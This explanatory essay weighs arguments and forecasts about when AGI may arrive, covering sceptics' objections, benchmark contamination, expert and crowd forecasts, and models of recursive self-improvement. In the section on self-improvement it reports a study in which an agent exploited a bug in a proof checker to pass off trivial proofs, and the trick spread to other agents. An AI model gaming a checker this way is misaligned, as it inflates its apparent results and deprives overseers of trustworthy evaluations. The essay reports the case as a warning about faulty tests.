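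LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He has left Meta to build an alternative at a start-up called AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He thinks a system needs a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that lets it predict what will happen next. His design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, uses this representation to make its predictions. Shown a glass rolling off a table, it should predict that the glass will fall and break, without trying to predict every pixel of the scene.

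Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out his main evidence, which compares the data a young child receives with the data a language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 2 megabytes of visual information a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about 3 bytes each takes in 60 terabytes. The child has received more data and has learned from it how objects behave.

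The comparison is weaker than it looks because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those terabytes are redundant. People born blind develop normal intelligence without any visual data, which suggests that its volume isn't what matters. Frontier models also train on images, not just text. Still, none of this shows that they understand the physical world as a child does. LeCun would have to reconsider if a system built around a language model learned to work in an unfamiliar kitchen about as fast as a person does.

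LeCun has a commercial interest in this dispute, since he was raising $1 billion for his own approach, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). But many academics without such an interest have agreed with him. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). The survey came before most of the results now cited for early AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that the split between academia and industry may partly reflect career choices, because researchers who believe in the present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them.

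Even if language models cannot lead to AGI, it may not be far off. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argues that a new approach could not go from first idea to AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models was little more than a paper or two, and that seven years later the models could pass almost any written exam. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI. Both points are fair, so the timing of a new approach remains very uncertain.

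### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the Hendrycks definition of AGI, has long argued that neural networks alone are too unreliable for general intelligence, and that developers should combine them with symbols and explicit rules. Bouchard cites a study by Apple researchers that fits this view. It found that models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when they were given the procedure for solving it. The puzzle is difficult partly because the solution is long. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, and one error ruins the solution.

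An agent can avoid the problem by writing a short program that applies the procedure. The Riemann proof came from a similar combination of a neural network and Lean. Both examples support Marcus's view of what a capable system needs, but developers already build such systems, so his view is a weaker reason to expect a long wait. A network that carried out procedures of thousands of steps without slips or outside tools would be evidence against his diagnosis.

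### Fixed skills and fast learning

In the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC test, François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this standard, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. A model can therefore gain skills without gaining intelligence. Bouchard relays Chollet's complaint that companies pay large workforces to write training examples that fix particular failures, which makes a model look more intelligent than it is.

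The post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* estimates that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II at least 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaStar system. AlphaStar studied human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice. The post adds that some top players suspected AlphaStar's results levelled off because its opponents played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar learned nothing from them.

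The figure of 2,500 leaves out the head start that evolution gives a human player, and it describes an older kind of system. A trained language model starts with broad knowledge and can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning, and the rise in scores during 2026 suggests that models are quickly getting better at it. Chollet's objection would be much weaker if models could learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with no more practice than people need.

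A model doesn't retain what it picks up in ordinary use, because its settings stay unchanged. A new employee becomes more useful over months, as they learn which colleagues to ask and which of last year's mistakes to avoid. A model can read notes from earlier sessions, but much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down. The obvious remedy is continual learning, in which the system keeps adjusting its settings as it works, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Developers release retrained models every few months, but these don't learn the details of one customer's office.

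One could test whether this matters by giving the same written notes to a fresh copy of an agent and to a copy with six months in the job. If the experienced copy did no better, notes would be an adequate substitute for lasting memory. If it did much better, developers would have solved continual learning. Either result would weaken the objection, but no published result comes close to settling it.

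### Predictions that have already failed

Sceptics made several claims in 2025 that were specific enough to check.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Language models retrieve information but do not invent solutions (LeCun), and have never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field (*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*) | Claude helped develop a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 |
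| Models will fail at a video game they have never seen (Bouchard) | The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 went from about 0.5% to 62.7% |
| Agents are not improving particularly quickly (Bouchard) | METR's 50% time horizon went from 3 hours to about a working week in 13 months |

LeCun's version of the claim, from an interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, could still be true in a narrower form. A person steered Claude and a program checked each step, and the ARC games are much simpler than commercial ones. But the flat denials were wrong, and the people who made them had been very confident. Bouchard, for example, put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%.

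The same results do not resolve other objections. A proof in Lean does not show whether a model can keep learning on the job, or do work whose quality no computer can check. The post on scaling gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps recordings so scarce that even teachers of the subject struggle to find any.

### Faulty tests

Two of the three rows above depend on benchmarks, which sceptics have good reasons to distrust. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. Developers long advertised new models by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and the best models scored about 80%.

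In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the results. Landgrebe and Smith describe its audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that the answers had been in the training data. Bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

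A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that harder tasks explain some of that gap.

Leaks are also hard to detect. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method. One check is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Some commercial models could do this, which knowledge of the subject doesn't explain.

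Selective reporting can inflate results even without a leak. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers, and published only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level.

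This weakens the evidence for AGI without adding evidence against it, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, because a faulty test can't show that an ability is missing. Researchers can check whether leaks explain the scores by writing new questions and keeping them secret. If scores fall sharply on the new questions, the sceptics are right about the old ones, but if scores hold up, leaks don't explain them. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month and evaluators independent of the AI companies, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

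### Dependable work

Even an accurate test may measure the wrong level of success. METR's best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate from an employee. The earlier curve gives a rough idea of the difference. With $k = 1$, the task length at success rate $p$ is

$$t = h \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99% success and about 1 minute at 99.9%. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR has too few tasks to measure such rare failures well.

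If the shape of the curve stayed the same, the 99% horizon would grow as fast as the 50% horizon. Growing from 10 minutes to 16 hours would take about 6.6 doublings at four months each, so the need for reliability would delay dependable agents by a little over two years. The delay would be longer if the rare failures have causes that general progress doesn't remove, as the history of other kinds of AI suggests. Bouchard recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but it did not.

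People also fail at long tasks, so the fair comparison is with human error rates. The objection would no longer hold if companies let agents run important processes unchecked for a year and found that the agents made serious errors no more often than their staff had.

### Text, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to Xataka. For a model that trains on 30 trillion tokens, that leaves room for a tenfold increase in data. A common rule is that training data should grow with the square root of compute, so ten times the data is enough for a hundred times the compute. At the 3.75-fold yearly growth from hardware and investment, compute would grow that much in about three and a half years. After that, developers would depend on other material, such as images,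 model-generated text and problems with checkable answers. If progress stayed fast after the text ran out, that would show that these sources are good enough.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the broader argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from the scaling law in the last section. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error requires multiplying compute by $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, that increase takes six years. But a model's average error is only a loose guide to its ability.

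Reinforcement learning has been a cheaper way to improve models, but Ord expects it to become more expensive. Suppose the first phase of training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 10. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double, but a second tenfold increase raises it from 200 to 1,100. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from early 2026, Ord thought that developers had room for about one tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matched the first phase, and could afford one more after that. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 rather than in 2026, so the rapid gains of 2026 don't contradict him. He also warned that METR's horizons might keep rising because companies use more computation on each answer, which the chart doesn't show.

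According to the post on scaling, Ord calculates that expanding reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That assumes no gain in efficiency, but *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum reply, points out that better algorithms and hardware would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if spending grew only as fast as the economy. The reply also suggests that a $100,000 query may be worth buying if it can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't.

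The disagreement is about whether algorithms would keep improving at their present rate if compute grew more slowly. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A four-month doubling time would become eight months, and going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month would take 27 months instead of 14.

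Compute growth depends in turn on investors. Constantin reports that LeCun warned in June 2026 of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. A crash would halt the growth in investment, but it would leave existing data centres and known algorithms in place. Ord's forecast will have been wrong if models are still improving at the 2026 rate at the end of 2028 without a steep rise in the cost of training and running them.

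## What do forecasts say, and how reliable are they?

Published dates for AGI run from the present day to the end of the century, and the most cited ones come from a few groups. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI and its median date. Anyone can post forecasts on the website Metaculus, and its figure comes from its own question list of 26 July.

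The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes two other company leaders, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median or stated date |
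|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | One AI system passes a fixed set of tests, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
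| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | AI performs like a Nobel laureate in several fields | January 2026 | Within one to two years |
| Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang | AGI, with no definition | September 2026 | Already here |

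Differences in definition explain only part of the spread between forecasts. The AI Impacts respondents were asked when AI could do every task, a harder standard than the 90% of non-physical work that the institute's panel was asked about. They still gave the earlier date, and they answered 16 months before the panel did.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

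A forecast of AGI is hard to use if it doesn't define the term. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions every year, and he rated two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee points out that nobody can grade the AGI prediction, because Benaich didn't say what would count as AGI.

### How wording moves the answer

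The clearest evidence that the wording of a question affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date given for full automation of occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by the time it takes to bring a technology into use, but the question was about whether machines could do the jobs, not whether employers would adopt the machines. In the latest survey the gap was still 56 years, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't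 fully understand it. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that they can't imagine a machine doing, while "every task" remains abstract.

Whatever the cause, many respondents must have been reacting to the question more than reporting a settled view. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a single definition can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in early October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. But 52.4% said that it needs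 a fundamental breakthrough.

Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists or will exist within five years, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 said both. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have compared their two answers.

The sample is too small for precise conclusions. If it were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 14% to 30% for the 22.3% figure and 43% to 62% for the 52.4% figure. An online poll isn't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The poll does show that some people who don't sell AI now also believe AGI already exists.

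### How forecasters arrive at a date

In a survey, researchers give the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, and the organisers report the median, or middle answer. These researchers know the field, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. The median also depends on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and got replies from about 10%. Frontier companies now publish less at those venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. They tend to expect AGI sooner, so having fewer of them in the sample may push the median later.

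The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic found a mistake in how it presented one question. Members of its forecasting panel had predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was.

Crowd forecasts react to news faster because people can change their answers at any time, and the forecasting site scores them once a question closes. But a question about AGI needs criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the target easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, and so makes the forecast dates earlier.

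Crowd forecasting earned its good record on questions with much shorter time horizons. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, all the Cup's questions closed within the season. The article also cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is impressive, but it is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting events as far off as 2050.

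Compute-based models estimate how much effective compute AGI needs and when developers will have it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$T = \frac{\log(C_{\text{AGI}} / C_{\text{now}})}{\log g}$$

$T$ is the number of years until AGI, $C_{\text{AGI}}$ is the effective compute it needs, $C_{\text{now}}$ is what developers have today, and $g$ is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, bases $C_{\text{AGI}}$ on estimates of the computation in a human brain. These estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that AGI requires the same amount of computation as a brain.

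An error in $C_{\text{AGI}}$ moves the forecast date less when effective compute grows faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error moves the date by three years. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, the rate from better hardware alone, the same error moves the date by 17 years. Cotra's median was about 2050, but models of this kind give about 2030 with newer growth figures.

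Trend extrapolation projects something measurable now, such as METR's time horizon, forward to a threshold. The weak point is the threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

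A simple calculation gives an idea of how much such judgements matter. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the older assumptions give

$$\log_2(6000/4) \times 5.5 \approx 58 \text{ months}$$

and the newer ones give

$$\log_2(2000/4) \times 4 \approx 36 \text{ months}$$

The AI Futures model is more complicated than this and allows for accelerating growth, but it has the same weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

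They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This is closer to what they want to predict, but it often depends on programmers' own estimates. In a METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers believed that the AI tools of early 2025 made them 20% faster, when the tools made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge their own speed just as badly.

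### The record so far

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected past predictions of AGI and found that forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. The data set was small, but the pattern suggests that forecasters were choosing a comfortable distance more than weighing evidence.

The AI Impacts surveys don't follow this pattern of forecasts staying about the same distance away. The median date for machines that beat people at every task was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. But the last two figures are in or near the range of those older forecasts. If the distance stops shrinking in the next survey while AI keeps improving quickly, forecasters may have returned to the old habit.

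Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past year and a half. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

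Stretching Amodei's "one to two years" by the same factor would give a range of one to six years. This range is a loose guide, because Todd's test covers a single period of rapid progress. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period and badly if progress slows.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, came about a year later. One event can't prove a probability wrong, but few of the experts can have expected a proof so soon.

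Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070. By 2025 it had fallen to about 2030, but by early 2026 it had risen to 2033.

Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because surveys, crowd forecasts and models all show it. I discount this agreement somewhat, since the people behind all three follow the same benchmark results and model releases.

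### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that the others expected later dates, and that readers should treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

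When AI Futures later graded the scenario, it found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The speed-up of research by AI, on which the whole scenario depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new version of the group's model, which put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had.

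The forecast dates then moved earlier again, by about a year and a half in April, slightly in August and sharply in November. The main reason in November was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

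Lifland and colleagues reasonably changed their forecast after a surprise and try to work out where their model failed, but the new dates rest heavily on one report about one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as a trade secret, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the pace had truly multiplied by anything from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with 80% of the gain due to AI, AI would multiply the pace by only about 1.24.

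Lifland and colleagues also try several other calculations, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these start from METR's estimate or from companies' reports about their own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Naam argues that data from real work suggest slower progress. Between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated their forecasts months ago, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

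### Three disagreements behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the remaining differences to three questions. The first is whether today's methods will lead to AGI with more compute and modest improvements, or whether it needs a new approach. The second is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. The third is how fast AI would advance after AGI, when AI may do much of the work of improving AI. They then describe four typical positions.

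| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Speed after AGI | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Today's methods are nearly enough | Fast | Fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Moderate advocate of a new approach | Needs specific innovations | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
| Sceptical advocate of a new approach | Deep learning has fundamental limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
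| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | Perhaps fast, but only inside companies | Economic change in the 2040s or later |

People can agree on a date for opposite reasons. Somebody who expects AGI in 2030 and 15 years of slow adoption will forecast a transformed economy in 2045. So will somebody who thinks AGI needs a new approach and expects it in 2040, followed by five years of adoption. Evidence that language models can't learn on the job would change the first forecast a lot but the second very little, because the second already assumes that a new approach is needed.

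The most useful evidence about capability would be how models from much larger training runs handle problems unlike anything in their training. Diffusion is harder to settle in advance, because today's adoption figures may not apply to AI that can help with its own adoption. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about 2030. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year, so economists are not alone in thinking that capability could advance well ahead of its effects.

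AI can start to accelerate research before it reaches the level of AGI, which could make AGI arrive sooner. Suppose AGI is six years away at the historical pace of progress. If AI multiplies that pace by a constant 1.7, the wait falls to about three and a half years. If the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the wait falls to less than two years. The data needed to tell which is happening, such as how much work AI companies get from each researcher and each chip, are mostly private.

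## Would progress stop at the human level?

If AI reaches the human level, nothing about software suggests that it would stay there. Human intelligence is limited by a brain that has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts and learns everything it knows in one lifetime. Software has different limits. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would plateau near human intelligence, at least when many AI systems work together. How far and how fast it would go past that level is much harder to say, and depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research enough to more than offset the research's growing difficulty.

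### What software can do that a brain can't

It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a researcher, and most of what she knows disappears when she dies. A developer can copy a trained model as fast as a computer can copy a file. The copy has everything the original learned, including what was in its working memory at that moment. The developer can also pause the model, store it or move it to a better computer.

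Software runs faster on better hardware. If a model did a researcher's work at ten times human speed, a thousand copies would do 10,000 years of research work in a year, provided the work divided neatly among them. A model's working memory can also grow far beyond a person's, and today's models already process several books within seconds.

Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, developers often run identical copies of a network on many chips and give each copy different examples. Each copy calculates how its settings should change, and all of them then apply the average change, so every copy learns from every example. People, by contrast, have to put what they learn into words for others to read. Models in ordinary use don't yet learn from one another by averaging changes in this way.

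Brains still have some advantages over machines, such as using very little energy. Genewein and colleagues also mention N. Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact concepts of the world because they communicate slowly, and that machines may never need to because they can exchange raw data. Models learn many concepts from human writing, so this difference would matter most for concepts that no person has formed yet.

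### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow all at once. The simplest is scaling, which means more compute, larger models and more data. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every one they run today. Even if no copy were more intelligent than a person, together they might outperform any human organisation.

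Sustaining that growth is difficult because text, money, chips or electricity may run short. Compute alone also does not make a single model smarter without limit. The strongest chess programs, for example, examine only a tiny fraction of possible games and win because they have good rules for choosing which moves to examine.

New methods could find such shortcuts, and might include networks that keep learning on the job or chips that work more like neurons. Nobody can forecast such inventions, but they may be needed to overcome one possible obstacle. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, argues that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. For instance, a model that had read only texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but people needed more than two centuries and many experiments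 to get there, so a fair test would let the model use experiments too. If Lerchner is right, progress beyond human knowledge would depend partly on physical experiments, many of which run at a fixed pace.

Superintelligence might also come from large groups of AI agents. A research institute solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, and agents exchange information much faster than people do. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for most layers of management. But human organisations gain from specialisation as well as size, and a thousand copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Today's groups of agents mostly just save time by working in parallel. How their abilities grow with the size of the group is an open question.

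The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Good had the idea in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a stricter definition, which counts only changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not those that only raise its performance on some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, agents, testing software and chips, rather than through a single program that rewrites itself.

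AI can contribute to this loop by improving designs and code. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI can also produce better training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, searched ahead from each position and found better moves than its network would have picked without searching. The network then trained on those moves, which made the next search better. Agents that divide their work well also free up compute for more agents, which can specialise further.

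AlphaZero could improve this way because the rules of a game determine who won. Nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence, let alone for intelligence beyond the human level, and a self-improvement loop with a faulty test may go badly wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. Training that rewarded the fake proofs would have made agents better at fooling the checker without improving their mathematics.

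### The mathematics of the feedback loop

A simple model, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, shows when recursive self-improvement would speed up by itself. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let $L$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-b}L^{k}$$

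The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $b = 1$, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth that the same effort produces. The exponent $k$ measures how much extra effort helps. With $k = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the growth, and a lower value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The constant $c$ sets the overall speed.

When people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so in suitable units $L = A$, and the growth rate becomes $cA^{k-b}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by $2^{b-k}$. With $b = 1$, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before if $k = 1.2$, and about 23% more if $k = 0.7$.

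The table shows how many times better the software becomes if the first doubling takes a year and $b = 1$.

| Years | $k = 0.7$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 32 | about 180 |
| 7 | 25 | 128 | about 137,000 |

With $k = 1.2$, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years, because doubling times that keep shrinking by the same factor add up to a finite total. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit would have to slow the growth before then. With $k = 0.7$, growth keeps slowing, but the software still becomes 25 times better in seven years without any new chips or staff. So AI could move well past the human level even if the loop never accelerated. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first, since after three years they differ by only a factor of two.

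The loop accelerates if $k$ is greater than $b$. Large teams usually duplicate some work, so $k$ is probably below 1, and the loop would accelerate only if ideas got harder to find fairly slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the ratio $k/b$ from past data. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. Other estimates they list for software efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold growth a year, which would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1. We therefore can't tell from past data whether a fully automated loop would accelerate.

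### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. Ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the quantities that are improving. If he is right, $A$ could double many times while AI became only slightly more intelligent.

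The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled every couple of years since the 1970s, but Bloom and colleagues estimated that maintaining this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Genewein and colleagues reply that it would be much easier to increase the number of AI researchers than human ones. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers in a little over a year. Without extra spending on hardware, this would take about two years.

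Adding AI researchers can speed up work where thinking is what holds research back, but it doesn't make a slow experiment finish sooner. Thorstad's objections are more convincing against indefinite acceleration than against a burst of a few years, which could be enough to take AI far past the human level.

### When experiments need more compute

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, but it doesn't give it more chips for their experiments. Whether this limit stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by picking out the few worth running. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A value above 1 means thinking can largely replace experimental compute, and a value below 1 means each is of little use without the other.

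Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for acceleration in each case, where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute in research. The last column uses $b = 1$ and $k = 1.2$, with $\gamma = 1/3$ in the middle row.

| Substitution | The loop accelerates if | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma > 1$ | $k > b$ | eventually 13% less time |
| $\sigma = 1$ | $(1-\gamma)k > b$ | 15% more time |
| $\sigma < 1$ | $b < 0$, so that ideas get easier to find | eventually twice as long |

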